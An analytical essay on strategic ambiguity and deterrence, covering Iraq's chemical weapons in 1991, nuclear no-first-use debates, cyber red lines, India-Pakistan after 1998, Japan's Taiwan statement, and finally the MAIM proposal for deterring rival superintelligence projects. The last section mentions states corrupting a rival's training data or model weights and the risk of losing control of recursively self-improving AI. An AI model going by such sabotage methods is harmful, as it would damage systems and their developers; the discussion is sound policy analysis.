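Schelling treats a 50% chance of a fine of 100 and a certain fine of 50 as equivalent threats, but research on crime suggests that the certain fine would deter ordinary people more. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that a high chance of being caught deters crime more effectively than a harsh sentence.

Nagin's conclusion is about how likely punishment is, which is separate from whether people know the odds. In *The Virtues of Uncertainty in Law* (2004), Baker, Harel and Kugler report an experiment in which uncertainty about either the size of a penalty or the chance of detection increased deterrence, even though the expected penalty stayed the same. In laboratory experiments by DeAngelo and Charness (2012), participants chose whether to "speed" and did so less often when they didn't know which enforcement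 regime applied.

These experiments give some support to the idea that people avoid unknown odds when deciding whether to break a rule. They are weaker evidence about red lines, because the participants knew the rule and were unsure only about enforcement, while a government facing a blurred line can persuade itself that its action is permitted. The penalties were also tiny compared with a war.

### Iraq's chemical weapons in 1991

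The best-known test of a vague threat is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had large stocks of chemical weapons and had used them often against Iran, but it did not use them against the American-led coalition that drove its army out of Kuwait. James Baker, then the American secretary of state, later attributed this restraint to the "calculated ambiguity" of American threats, which had hinted at nuclear retaliation without promising it.

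President George H. W. Bush publicly left open whether the United States would use nuclear weapons against Iraq, but this was a bluff. Sagan (2000), in *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats*, draws on the memoirs of American leaders to show that Bush had ruled them out in December 1990, even in response to a chemical attack. Bush's letter to Saddam Hussein of 9 January 1991 warned of "a terrible price" if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, destroyed Kuwait's oil fields or sponsored terrorism against the coalition. Secretary of State James Baker made a more specific, non-nuclear threat to the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, saying that the United States would aim to remove the regime if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons.

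Walter Boomer, the Marine commander in the Gulf, departed from the official American line when a reporter asked him how the United States would answer a chemical attack. He promised "something worse, something terrible", but later admitted that he had made it up.

Several Iraqis said afterwards that the threat had worked. Wafic al-Samarrai, who had headed Iraq's military intelligence, said he and others had told Saddam that the Americans would answer chemical weapons with nuclear ones. An analysis hosted by the Federation of American Scientists also credits the threat of retaliation. Iraq had chemical warheads for its missiles and fired conventional ones at Israel, so it had the means to attack Israel with chemical weapons.

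Sagan gives reasons to doubt the Iraqi testimony. Senior officials made these claims to UN inspectors in 1995, when Iraq gained sympathy by presenting itself as the victim of nuclear threats. Saddam may also have preferred to tell his commanders that he was sparing Iraq a nuclear attack rather than that he feared losing power. Iraq also carried out two of the three acts that Bush's letter warned against. It set fire to the Kuwaiti oil fields, and Saddam ordered terrorist attacks on American targets.

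Iraqi records captured after 2003 make the American threat look even weaker. *Why Saddam never used chemical arms* (Buch and Sagan, 2013) reports that Aziz refused to deliver Bush's letter and that Saddam may never have read it. Days after Baker's warning, Saddam was having chemical and biological weapons readied for use against Israeli and Saudi cities, but only in "great necessity". Years later, he told his American interrogators that he hadn't used them because Iraq's sovereignty was not in danger.

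The Washington Institute's *Captured Documents* (2010) reports a further difficulty raised by David Palkki, who helped run the archive of these records. Saddam thought the United States might use nuclear weapons over Kuwait whether or not he used chemical ones, and believed it had wanted to overthrow him since the late 1970s, so neither threat gave him much new reason for restraint. Palkki still thought deterrence had worked, but for several reasons combined. *Deterrence in the Gulf War* (Golov, 2013), which also used captured records, concluded that American and Israeli deterrence played only a minimal role in Iraq's decision not to use chemical weapons against Israel.

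On this evidence, the nuclear hint may have contributed to Saddam's restraint but probably wasn't the main reason. He was keeping his weapons to protect his regime, and the coalition stopped before Baghdad. According to Buch and Sagan, Iraq's leaders believed these weapons had stopped the coalition, since the Americans had not overthrown Saddam even after he burned the oil fields.

### The commitment trap

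Sagan's main objection to calculated ambiguity is that it could work and still be a mistake. A nuclear hint mainly changes what the president would lose by doing nothing after an attack. It doesn't change the country's weapons, its interests or the harm it would suffer in return, all of which an opponent can estimate in advance. If the hint deters, it does so by making nuclear retaliation more likely should the other side attack anyway, a problem Sagan calls the "commitment trap".

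Suppose that without any hint of nuclear retaliation, there is a 20% chance of a chemical attack and a 1% chance that the president would answer one with nuclear weapons. The overall chance of nuclear use is then 0.2%. If a hint halves the chance of an attack to 10% but raises the chance of a nuclear response to an attack to 10%, the overall chance of nuclear use rises fivefold, to 1%.

Kennedy's conduct in 1962 is Sagan's best evidence that a vague threat can commit a president to act. In September Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba. When the missiles turned up in October, he told his advisers, "Last month I should have said that we don't care." He felt that the warning obliged him to respond. But because he hadn't specified a response, he still had some choice about how, and he began with a naval blockade instead of the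 air strike for which his staff had drafted a speech.

The survey experiment on nuclear threats described earlier is evidence against the trap, because its American respondents did not punish a president for backing down from an ambiguous threat. They disapproved more of a president who used nuclear weapons. Leaders may still believe that backing down would ruin them, as Kennedy seems to have believed, and foreign governments may judge them differently than voters do.

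Defenders of vague nuclear threats can't claim, though, that such threats both influence rivals and leave a president free not to act. A threat that puts no pressure on a president to carry it out should have little influence on a rival, and one that does create that pressure carries the danger Sagan describes. Governments seem to value the freedom not to act, because, as *Standoffs* notes, nuclear powers making demands have rarely threatened nuclear use explicitly.

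Sagan also warns that nuclear threats may weaken a government's control over its chemical or biological weapons, making it more likely to use them by accident, without authorisation or after a false warning. This concern has some support from Iraq, where Buch and Sagan find strong evidence that in January 1991 Saddam arranged for others to order chemical and biological attacks if a strike on Baghdad killed him. An American conventional strike that accidentally cut him off from his forces could then have set off the attack that Washington was trying to deter.

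### Whether to rule out using nuclear weapons first

A state could avoid the commitment trap by promising never to use nuclear weapons first. China has promised this since its first nuclear test in 1964. The United States has not, and in its 2022 nuclear review it said only that it would consider nuclear use "in extreme circumstances" to defend vital interests. Nobody has defined those circumstances, so a rival considering a large conventional attack can't be sure the conflict would stay conventional.

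Mazzone (2024) argues in *The Illogic of US Nuclear Declaratory Policy in Today's Strategic Environment* that this vagueness made sense when the Soviet army looked too strong for NATO to stop. President Eisenhower thought that even ten more Western divisions would make little difference against 175 Soviet ones. In 2024, the head of Britain's armed forces said that NATO had three times as many combat aircraft as Russia and would win quickly. A threat to use nuclear weapons first adds less to deterrence when the defender can already defeat the attack.

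The balance in Asia is closer, and there Mazzone relies more on other arguments. One is that a nuclear threat made to deter China might encourage Russia, which could assume that Washington would avoid two nuclear crises at once. Another is that leaving open the possibility of using nuclear weapons on Taiwan's behalf could embolden supporters of independence. Mazzone supports this second argument with a study in which Taiwanese became more supportive of formal independence after seeing evidence of American military aircraft nearby, but that is weak evidence of how nuclear policy would affect them.

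Supporters of ambiguity reply that a president may need a last-ditch threat to stop a crisis or war from getting worse. Allies near stronger enemies have a particular interest in keeping that option open. But the option can make an opponent more afraid of an American first strike, which, by the logic of Ellsberg's critical risk, gives it more reason to strike first.

A pledge not to use nuclear weapons first helps only if rivals believe it. According to Seibt, the 2022 American review warned that China's new forces could allow it to include "limited nuclear first use" in its strategy, despite its pledge. A state can break such a pledge in minutes, so the weapons it chooses and how it deploys them probably reassure rivals more than the pledge does.

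Sagan proposed a narrower change, replacing the nuclear hint against chemical and biological attacks with a firm promise of "prompt and devastating" conventional retaliation. A president would be much more willing to carry out that promise. If the nuclear hint had as little effect in 1991 as the captured records suggest, the United States would also lose little by giving it up.

### Thresholds for cyberattack

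Cyberattacks range from stealing emails to shutting down a power grid, with no obvious point at which they become acts of war. In 2014 NATO's members agreed that a cyberattack could trigger their promise of mutual defence, but said they would decide case by case. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review said that the "extreme circumstances" in which the United States would consider using nuclear weapons could include non-nuclear attacks on civilian infrastructure, and many readers took this to cover cyberattacks.

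In June 2021 President Biden tried to set a clearer red line by giving Vladimir Putin a list of 16 kinds of critical infrastructure, including energy and water, that he said should be off limits to attack. Critics said the list seemed to imply that attacks on anything else were acceptable, which is the standard objection to clear red lines.

The earlier example suggests that a clear line may still be better for cyberattacks. Governments usually answer them with sanctions, criminal charges or hacking of their own, which are light punishments compared with war. Victims may also fail to identify the attacker. If the victim has an even chance of blaming the right state, a punishment of 16 deters only as much as a certain punishment of 8. In the example, this is enough to hold an opponent at a clear line at 5, but not to stop it from going to 10 when the line is blurred. If the expected punishment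 falls below 5, neither line works.

Attackers also use ambiguity. *Ambiguous Approach* (Lazovic, 2020) describes how states in the "gray zone" between peace and war combine measures short of war, gradual pressure and deliberate obscurity, often because they lack the power or legitimacy to use force openly. The victim may not know who acted or what they intended. Schelling's advice to punish visible preparations is hard to follow in such cases, because code planted in a power company's computers may be meant for spying, sabotage or both.

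## What happens when the uncertainty is removed

A government that could trace every cyberattack and read the attacker's intentions would know better how to respond, but it would not necessarily be less likely to end up in a war, even though Fearon traced many wars to private information. Uncertainty can end when one state learns something in secret, when two rivals learn the same thing without being sure that the other has, or when a government announces it to everyone. Secret learning can make war more likely, and even an announcement may deter a large attack while encouraging a small one.

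### A state that studies its own strength

States often don't know how well they would do in a war. They try to find out through secret exercises and weapons tests, or by quietly estimating how voters would react to losses. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) models how these efforts affect bargaining between two states, a proposer and a receiver.

At the start, neither state knows the receiver's strength. The receiver decides whether to spend resources to find it out, and keeps both the decision and anything it learns secret. The proposer then offers the receiver a share of what they are disputing, and the receiver either accepts or goes to war.

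Suppose a proposer and a receiver dispute $100, and war is worth $35 to the proposer. To the receiver, war may be worth anything from $6 to $94, with every value equally likely, so the average is $50. If learning the exact value is too expensive, the receiver doesn't find out. Because neither side knows the value, the proposer offers $50, the receiver accepts, and there is no war.

But an offer of exactly $50 also gives the receiver the strongest reason to investigate. The receiver is then undecided between accepting and fighting, so almost anything it learned could determine its choice. In this example, the information is worth $11 to a receiver that expects a $50 offer, so it is tempted to buy the information at any price below $11.

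The proposer then has to consider that the receiver may know its own strength. An informed receiver accepts only an offer worth at least what it expects from war. Because that amount varies widely among informed receivers, offering another dollar would win over few more of them, but the proposer would have to pay it to all those that would have accepted anyway. Its best offer to an informed receiver is therefore only $35.50. An uninformed receiver still expects $50 from war and rejects this offer, so the proposer can start a war by making an offer meant for an informed one.

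War is most likely when the cost of investigating is intermediate. At $12, the receiver never investigates and the risk of war is zero. At $5, it investigates about 86% of the time and the risk is 71%. At $4, it always investigates and the risk falls to 66%, because a receiver that discovers it is weak will accept the low offer.

More uncertainty can also bring more peace in this way. Suppose learning still costs $5, but the range of possible war values widens slightly, to $4–$96. The information is then worth a little over $5 even to a receiver that expects the low offer, so the receiver always investigates.

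| What war might be worth to the receiver | Risk of war |
|---|---|
| $30 to $70 | 0% |
| $20 to $80 | 61% |
| $6 to $94 | 71% |
| $4 to $96 | 67% |

The fall at the end is small and follows a much larger rise. Gibilisco and colleagues find that the fall occurs only when learning is moderately costly, the initial uncertainty is large compared with the costs of war, and that uncertainty is mainly about the receiver's own costs. More uncertainty about who would win never makes war less likely. This fits Fey and Ramsay's finding that uncertainty about costs is less dangerous than uncertainty about strength.

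The example also depends on some receivers gaining from war. The proposer would rather fight than give up more than $65, so a receiver who values war at more than that cannot be bought off. Fearon assumed that war always destroys enough to leave room for a bargain. When the uncertainty is only about the receiver's costs, the peaceful effect appears only if that assumption fails for some receivers, perhaps because a war would keep their government in power. The model therefore gives little support to a government that wants to create doubt, since nobody in it chooses to be ambiguous and more doubt leads to more war in most cases.

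Information can also raise the risk of war when it reaches the side making the demands. In *Learning to Fight* (Fey 2015), a state at first considers any chance of winning from 0% to 100% equally likely, while its rival knows the true figure. If they dispute $100 and war costs each $10, the state's best demand is $90, which carries an 80% chance that the rival will fight.

Suppose the state then loses a skirmish. It concludes that it is probably weaker than it thought and lowers its demand to $70. But the rival is now more likely to be strong enough to refuse, and the risk of war rises to 84%. If the state had won the skirmish, the risk would have fallen to 67%. The two outcomes are equally likely beforehand, so on average the skirmish lowers the risk to about 76%. Fey finds other conditions in which a long series of such signals almost certainly raises the risk of war, although that risk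 disappears once the state knows everything.

### When two states learn the same thing separately

Even when both sides are well informed, each may worry about what the other believes. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) models two armed groups that repeatedly choose between peace and a surprise attack. If the value of lasting peace is common knowledge, peace can last as long as that value is greater than what a group gets by attacking a peaceful neighbour.

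Now suppose each group has its own estimate of the value of peace, and the estimates are very accurate but not identical. Each group has to consider that the other may value peace slightly less and attack. Let W be what a group gets if both attack at once, and S what it gets if it stays peaceful and the other attacks. For two equally armed groups, peace then requires

V > F + (W − S)

The added term, W − S, is what a group saves by attacking a neighbour that is about to attack it. This term stays in the condition no matter how accurate the estimates become, as long as they remain private.

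Suppose V is 100, F is 80, W is 30 and S is 20. Peace needs a value of 90, so it lasts. Both groups then buy heavier weapons, which make war worse for everyone but worst for the victim of a surprise attack. F falls to 70, W to 20 and S to −20. If the value of peace were common knowledge, the weapons would help by lowering the value peace needs from 80 to 70. With private estimates, they raise it from 90 to 110, and peace breaks down.

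Chassang and Padro i Miquel expect extremely destructive weapons to deter even so. If a war would ruin both sides no matter who started it, neither side gains by attacking first. Nuclear weapons may fit this description, but only if neither side can destroy the other's weapons before it retaliates. Ellsberg's example of vulnerable missiles in Europe shows the danger when one side can.

In this model, giving each side better private information may not remove the fear of surprise attack. A public fact can remove that fear if each side knows that the other has seen the fact and drawn the same conclusion. A government that wants to reassure a rival may therefore do better with a public inspection than with a private briefing to each side.

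Openness about new weapons may have another benefit. In the model in *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2013), peace prevails when everyone can see a state decide to arm, because the threat of preventive war deters any sudden build-up. If a state can arm undetected, it may try to finish an arsenal before its rivals notice, and they may attack first without conclusive evidence. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, by contrast, disclosure could reduce attacks but lead to more weapons, which matters to a government that wants to limit arms as well as war.

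Certainty is also dangerous when it is mistaken. Schub's *Are You Certain?* uses declassified documents on American Cold War crises to measure how certain leaders were about an opponent's military. Certainty led to peace when leaders had good reason for it, but not when they were overconfident. Overconfidence was most likely when the people making the estimates left out the officials in charge of diplomacy, or when leaders had no combat experience.

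### Unpredictable wars and fewer disputes

*How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset* (Bas and Schub 2016) tested whether states are more cautious when they cannot predict how a war would end. Earlier research had mostly compared the strength of the two opponents. But even a war between very unequal opponents is hard to predict if a powerful outsider might join it, so Bas and Schub built a measure that includes every state that might matter and gives stronger states more weight. Uncertainty on this measure is highest when several powerful states are about equally strong.

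They compared this measure with data on militarized interstate disputes, taking account of distance, shared borders, type of government, rivalries and alliances. Chicago Policy Review's summary, *When Does War Transpire?*, reports that moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of uncertainty lowered the estimated probability of conflict from 15.6% to 9.7% and the expected number of new conflicts in a year from about 11 to less than 1.

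A second version of the measure divided the world into five regions. The expected number of conflicts in a region with high uncertainty was about a quarter of the number in a region with low uncertainty. The link between regional uncertainty and the probability of a conflict was weaker, and not statistically significant in some versions of the analysis.

These results support the idea that uncertainty encourages caution, but they don't show precisely how much. The probability of conflict fell by 38% while the yearly number of conflicts fell by more than 90%, so the estimated effect depends heavily on the method. Militarized disputes include threats and shows of force as well as battles, so the study is better evidence about provocation than about war. The measure of uncertainty depends on how power is spread among states. Because that changes slowly, the measure may partly reflect other differences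 between historical periods.

This uncertainty came from having several strong states in the world, not from any government refusing to say what it would do. The closest policy would be McFaul's proposal for allied ambiguity over Taiwan. The study has much less bearing on hiding weapons or red lines.

Fey reports, however, that Kaplow and Gartzke, using a different measure of military uncertainty, found preliminary support for the usual view that less uncertainty means less conflict. Gibilisco and colleagues warn that all such comparisons can mislead, because states choose how much to find out, and the same conditions that make war likely or unlikely may affect that choice. For example, if states investigate most when war would be very costly, informed states could look peaceful even if their secret knowledge made war more likely.

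### India and Pakistan after the tests of 1998

In May 1998 India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons. According to *Ten Years of Instability in a Nuclear South Asia* (Kapur, 2008), the tests ended years of speculation about whether the two countries, long suspected of having secret programmes, would openly become nuclear powers.

In February 1999 the prime ministers of India and Pakistan signed the Lahore Declaration, in which they promised to prevent both nuclear and conventional conflict. Within months, Pakistani forces had seized positions near Kargil, on India's side of the Line of Control that divides Kashmir. The two countries fought there for about eight weeks.

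Many scholars explain Kargil by the stability-instability paradox, in which a low risk of nuclear escalation encourages smaller wars. Kapur (2005), in *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace*, argues that the paradox fits Cold War Europe better, where the Soviet Union had the stronger conventional forces and would have benefited if nuclear weapons had not been a factor. Pakistan's conventional forces were weaker than India's, so if nuclear escalation had been very unlikely, Pakistan would have lost its main protection and should have been more careful.

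In Kapur's account, Pakistan was bold because a full-scale war might well have turned nuclear. Pakistan could take territory in a limited attack and expect India to avoid a large response. The danger would also attract outside mediators, who might help it get a better settlement over Kashmir than it could get alone.

Ganguly (2008), in *Nuclear Stability in South Asia*, emphasises that India kept the war limited by not crossing the Line of Control or opening a second front. Ganguly denies that American diplomacy or concern for India's image explains this restraint, since the same government had defied world opinion the year before by testing nuclear weapons. That leaves Pakistan's nuclear weapons as the explanation. Ganguly (2009), in *Toward Nuclear Stability in South Asia*, concludes that two crises of the period would have become full-scale wars without nuclear weapons.

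Both effects can come from the same change in beliefs. Suppose India would gain 10 from a large invasion that stayed conventional, and lose 190 if Pakistan responded with nuclear weapons. By the usual formula, India holds back if it puts the chance of a nuclear response above 5%. Suppose that before the tests Indian leaders saw a 40% chance that Pakistan had usable weapons, and a 10% chance that it would use them to avoid defeat if it did. They then put the chance of a nuclear response at 4%, and India is willing to invade. If the tests convince them that the weapons work, their estimate rises to 10% and India holds back. Pakistan can foresee this and seize a few mountain posts that it would otherwise have left alone.

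The tests could therefore have made a full-scale war less likely and a small one more likely. The two scholars disagree mainly about what would have happened without the weapons. Ganguly's argument requires that India would have been ready to invade, and Kapur's requires that Pakistan would have been unwilling to attack. New Paradigms Forum's *South Asian Stability & Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* reports that Kapur thinks the crises ended without full-scale war for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons. That view is hard to reconcile with the 2005 article, which attributes India's restraint to nuclear danger. Still, Pakistan could feel safe as long as it expected India to hold back, whatever India's reasons were.

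The effect of openness about the weapons is harder to determine. Pakistan was already supporting insurgents in Kashmir in the early 1990s, when its nuclear capability was still undeclared. In the example, if India had been 90% sure of Pakistan's weapons before the tests, the chance of a nuclear response would already have been 9%, and the tests would have raised it only slightly.

*Posturing for Peace?* offers another explanation, that how a state plans to use its nuclear weapons matters more than merely having them. Pakistan moved from a "catalytic" posture, meant to draw in an outside power, to one of "asymmetric escalation", which threatens nuclear use in response to a conventional attack. A state can hardly make this threat clearly while denying that it has the weapons, so the effect of the new posture is hard to separate from that of the tests.

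After the tests, India knew that Pakistan had nuclear weapons but still did not know how large an Indian attack would lead Pakistan to use them. Kapur's argument depends on this uncertainty, because Pakistan was relying on India's fear that a bigger war might turn nuclear. Kargil therefore shows at most what can happen when a state reveals its weapons but does not make clear when it would use them.

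The timing could be a coincidence. India and Pakistan had fought three wars in the 51 years before the tests, or about one every 17 years. At that rate, there would have been roughly an 11% chance of another war within two years even if the tests had changed nothing. That is low enough to suggest a link between the tests and the 1999 war, but we can't know whether the war would have happened if both arsenals had stayed undeclared. Tellis, Fair and Medby, who relied almost entirely on Indian and Pakistani sources, concluded more cautiously that nuclear weapons might not do much to reduce competition between the two countries. India's restraint also did not last. It bombed a target inside Pakistan in 2019 and struck there again in May 2025.

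### Japan's statement on Taiwan

Japan clarified when it might fight. On 7 November 2025, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told a parliamentary committee that a Chinese naval blockade of Taiwan could become a "survival-threatening situation" for Japan. Under Japanese law, such a situation allows the government to use force in collective self-defence, meaning to help another country under attack. *Few signs of thaw in Japan-China relations* (Johnson and Yoshida, 2026) reports that no sitting prime minister had given such a specific example before.

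The statement was less definite than the reaction to it suggests. Takaichi said that a blockade could qualify, so her government could still decide that it did not. Unlike Biden, she did not say that her country would defend Taiwan. China also already had good reason to expect Japan to get involved, since Taiwan is about 120 kilometres from Japan's Yonaguni Island and more than 99% of Japan's imports and exports travel by sea. If the statement raised Beijing's estimate of the chance of Japanese intervention from 50% to 55%, for example, it would add little to deterrence.

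Takaichi says her position is the same as that of earlier governments, while American intelligence agencies have called her remark "a significant shift". Both could be right if her predecessors privately held the same view. According to Xinhua's *China says Japanese authorities fail to correct wrongdoings* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman objected to her public remark, saying that she had "blatantly signaled a potential military intervention" and damaged the political basis of relations.

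China stopped buying Japanese seafood again, warned its citizens against visiting Japan, and restricted exports of rare earths and of goods with both civilian and military uses. Johnson and Yoshida report that Chinese exports of yttrium oxide to Japan fell by 98% in the first nine months of 2026, from 887 tons a year earlier to 18. Shipments of dysprosium and terbium oxides, which manufacturers use in high-performance magnets, almost stopped. Even so, 49% of the firms in an October survey by PwC Japan planned to keep their existing operations in China, up from 39% a year earlier.

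Relations showed some signs of improvement by the autumn. In September a former Japanese foreign minister, Takeshi Iwaya, met senior Chinese ministers in Beijing. CNA's *Decoding Japan PM Takaichi’s ‘important neighbour’ message to China* (2026) reported in October that experts thought both governments were exploring ways to repair relations. But Naoko Aoki, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, pointed out that Iwaya is not close to Takaichi, so his welcome may have emphasised how bad relations were between the two countries' leaders. Jiji Press's *1 Year On, China Maintains Hard-Line Stance against Japan* (2026) reported that China was still refusing talks between the two governments a year after the statement.

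The statement has therefore hurt Japan economically as well as diplomatically. The export controls have disrupted supplies for its carmakers and electronics firms, and a shortage of dual-use goods could slow its arms production. Some of this damage may be temporary. Ke Long, an economist at the Tokyo Foundation, expects the restrictions to push Japan to rely less on Chinese supplies, which would leave China with less leverage in a later crisis.

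The effect on Japan's military security is much harder to judge. China has not blockaded Taiwan since the statement, but it had not done so before either. Trade figures do not show whether Beijing now thinks Japan more likely to fight, or whether Japan is more likely to come under attack. Better evidence would be a lasting change in Chinese military activity around Japan or in China's plans for a war over Taiwan. Even then, one case could not show how much of the change Takaichi's words caused, since China also objects to Japan's military build-up.

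That build-up is continuing. Japan is due to revise its three main security documents by the end of 2026, and they will almost certainly include a large increase in defence spending. Rumi Aoyama of Waseda University thinks that China's pressure is partly an attempt to restrain these plans, and that the economic part of it has achieved little. Japan might have spent more on defence anyway, so the increase can't simply be attributed to the statement.

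China's punishment may have made the statement more convincing, since by Fearon's test a statement is informative only if the speaker risks or loses something by making it. Takaichi's original remark may have carried little risk, but she has now refused for a year to retract it while Japanese firms lost money over it. Beijing could take this as a sign that Japan is serious about Taiwan, or conclude that she is afraid of looking weak at home. Global Times' *Takaichi claims to stick to bilateral diplomatic document with China* (2026) quotes a Chinese expert who says she is trying to keep right-wing support while stabilising relations.

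Takaichi has since moved partly back towards ambiguity. On 19 November 2026, after a regional summit in Shenzhen, she said Japan's position on Taiwan had not changed since its 1972 joint statement with China. When reporters asked about her remark the year before, she said she could not comment on hypothetical scenarios. Global Times' *Time for Takaichi to retract her erroneous ‘survival-threatening situation’ remarks* (2026) called this evasion and said a retraction should be the first step towards better relations.

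## Red lines and hidden progress between rival AI programmes

Japan's statement concerned a blockade, which everyone would notice. Governments that threatened each other over advanced AI would be trying to prevent something much harder to see, because most of the work happens on computers inside private companies. They might also disagree about which kinds of AI development were too dangerous to tolerate.

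In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out the best-known threat of this kind. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and argue that no great power would let a rival build it. The rival might use it to dominate everyone else, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. Other states would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, and a state that expected this would have less reason to start. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

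### What MAIM threatens

The threat escalates in stages, starting with spies reading developers' messages. Hackers or bribed insiders could then secretly corrupt the training data or the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) to make the finished system perform badly. If that failed, a state could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, then fire missiles at it, and finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles are probably unnecessary. They also think a state could not easily protect its project, since building a large data centre deep underground might take three to five times as long as usual and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars.

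Unlike nuclear deterrence, MAIM does not rely on retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) describe it as preemption in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Sabotage works by making the victim's project fail, so the saboteur doesn't need a second-strike force and the victim doesn't need to know who attacked it.

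A state that threatens to sabotage a rival's AI programme has to know how close the rival is to a dangerous system, and whether a data centre is training one or only serving customers. The rival has to know that other states are ready to sabotage its programme, and what would make them do so. Hendrycks and colleagues say this readiness must be common knowledge, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war.

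Secret sabotage fits badly with that requirement, because a developer who blames a failed training run on a software bug does not learn that it crossed anyone's red line. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which Hendrycks and colleagues count as an advantage because it gives saboteurs cover.

### The argument over the red line

*Superintelligence Strategy* says states would sabotage "destabilizing" AI projects. Hendrycks has since emphasised one example, an "intelligence recursion", in which many AI systems design their own successors without human help. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish this from current research, in which AI assists human researchers.

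The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, agrees that states will not simply accept a rival's superintelligence, but doubts that MAIM would stop one. Its *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists seven conditions for deterrence, three of which concern the red line. A state must be unable to do what is forbidden without crossing the line, and its rival must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly. MIRI considers the lack of such a line MAIM's main weakness.

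AI's contribution to research grows gradually, so a state can approach a recursion in steps that each look too small to justify a crisis. A company trying to build a better programming assistant will probably also build a better AI researcher, since the skills overlap. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can extend its abilities after training. A state could therefore get close to the red line, or cross it, without having decided to.

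A line at full recursion also leaves little time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, but MIRI thinks a recursion might move too fast for a rival to identify it and respond. MIRI would prefer to draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can monitor more easily. This would delay some of AI's benefits.

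In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney similarly object that no single event in AI development is as unmistakable as a nuclear missile launch. MAIM leaves unclear which act is forbidden. With Taiwan, by contrast, everyone knows that the United States wants to deter an invasion, even though it has not said whether it would respond to one.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion is a usable red line, and that deterrence does not require a precise one. They write that "ambiguity can be an asset". American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, but have not said how destructive it would have to be. No cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. Lawmakers also deliberately use vague terms such as "reasonable", and people still adjust their behaviour to the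 law.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a red line can be too vague. A rival would learn very little from a threat to sabotage "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), because people use the term for many different things. They want states to start with ambiguous lines and clarify them through continuing talks, with inspections that would let states enforce more precise limits. MIRI also wants clearer lines eventually. The two sides disagree about the meantime, when Hendrycks and Khoja think ambiguous threats can keep the peace.

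### Whether the comparisons hold

The power grid is an easier case. A nationwide blackout would be obvious at once, a foreign government would gain little from causing one in peacetime, and the punishment might be nuclear. In the first example of a nuclear response, an attacker that stood to gain 10 or lose 990 held back if it saw even a 1% chance of retaliation.

A bid for superintelligence could reverse those numbers. If a state would gain 990 from success and lose 10 if sabotage ended the project, the threshold is 990/1,000, or 99%. The state would go ahead unless it was almost certain that sabotage would stop it, so a threat could be only slightly ambiguous and still deter it.

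Even a 99% chance of sabotage may be too low to deter a state, because it also loses by holding back. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, who object that a state loses about as much by halting its programme as by having a rival destroy it. If both losses are 10, a state does better by trying unless sabotage is certain.

The threat is stronger if a state can keep the rest of its AI industry by holding back, and might lose much more than a single project if it doesn't. If the state would lose 10 by holding back and 500 from the rival's response, the threshold falls to 1,000/1,490, or about 67%. But a response that harmful would probably mean attacking far more than one data centre. MIRI likewise says that MAIM may need threats of broader punishment, which carry a greater risk of escalation.

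MIRI also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. A developer whose training run goes wrong can return to an earlier saved version. In the simulated crises that MIRI describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, but this only slowed the projects down. MIRI admits that there were few simulations, and players in a game may miss methods that a real intelligence agency would find.

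The gain may be smaller than these examples assume. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let a state disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival. If leaders agreed, they would be easier to deter from racing. But they would also have less reason to risk a war by sabotaging a rival's programme, so their threats to do so would be less credible.

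The comparison with law has a different problem, which is that the United States and China have no judge to settle their disputes. When people disagree in court about what was reasonable, a judge hears the evidence and decides, and earlier decisions help people predict later ones. The United States and China would each decide for itself whether the other had gone too far, while afraid of losing. Regular talks could build some shared expectations, as Hendrycks and Khoja hope, but there would be few past cases to learn from, and governments would keep some of them secret.

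Wildeford and Delaney point out that, because of the 2018 American nuclear review, China would have to consider the risk of a nuclear response before launching a cyberattack on an American AI project. The review's vague threat, which is meant to protect the power grid, might therefore also protect an American bid for superintelligence.

As a fallback, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race. The state would have to spend money on protection, and might choose safer methods if others threatened it only over the riskiest ones. This is plausible, but it supports slowing a rival down by force, and each attack could provoke a response.

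Their case for ambiguity is strongest when a state advances gradually. Such a state may stop early, as the earlier examples of blurred red lines showed, because each further step is more likely to cross the line. But this works only if the state knows roughly how far it has gone and believes its rival can see this too.

### When the progress is hidden

When a rival's red line is unclear, a state developing AI may act carefully because it does not know what the rival will tolerate. If the state hides its progress, the uncertainty is more dangerous because the rival must decide whether to attack without knowing what the state has achieved.

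*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) describes two possible mistakes a state could make when judging a rival's AI programme. In a false positive, the state sabotages a harmless project. For example, China might stockpile advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, and the United States might conclude that it was racing for superintelligence. In a false negative, the state misses a real bid for superintelligence, perhaps because its spies do not hear about a new model design.

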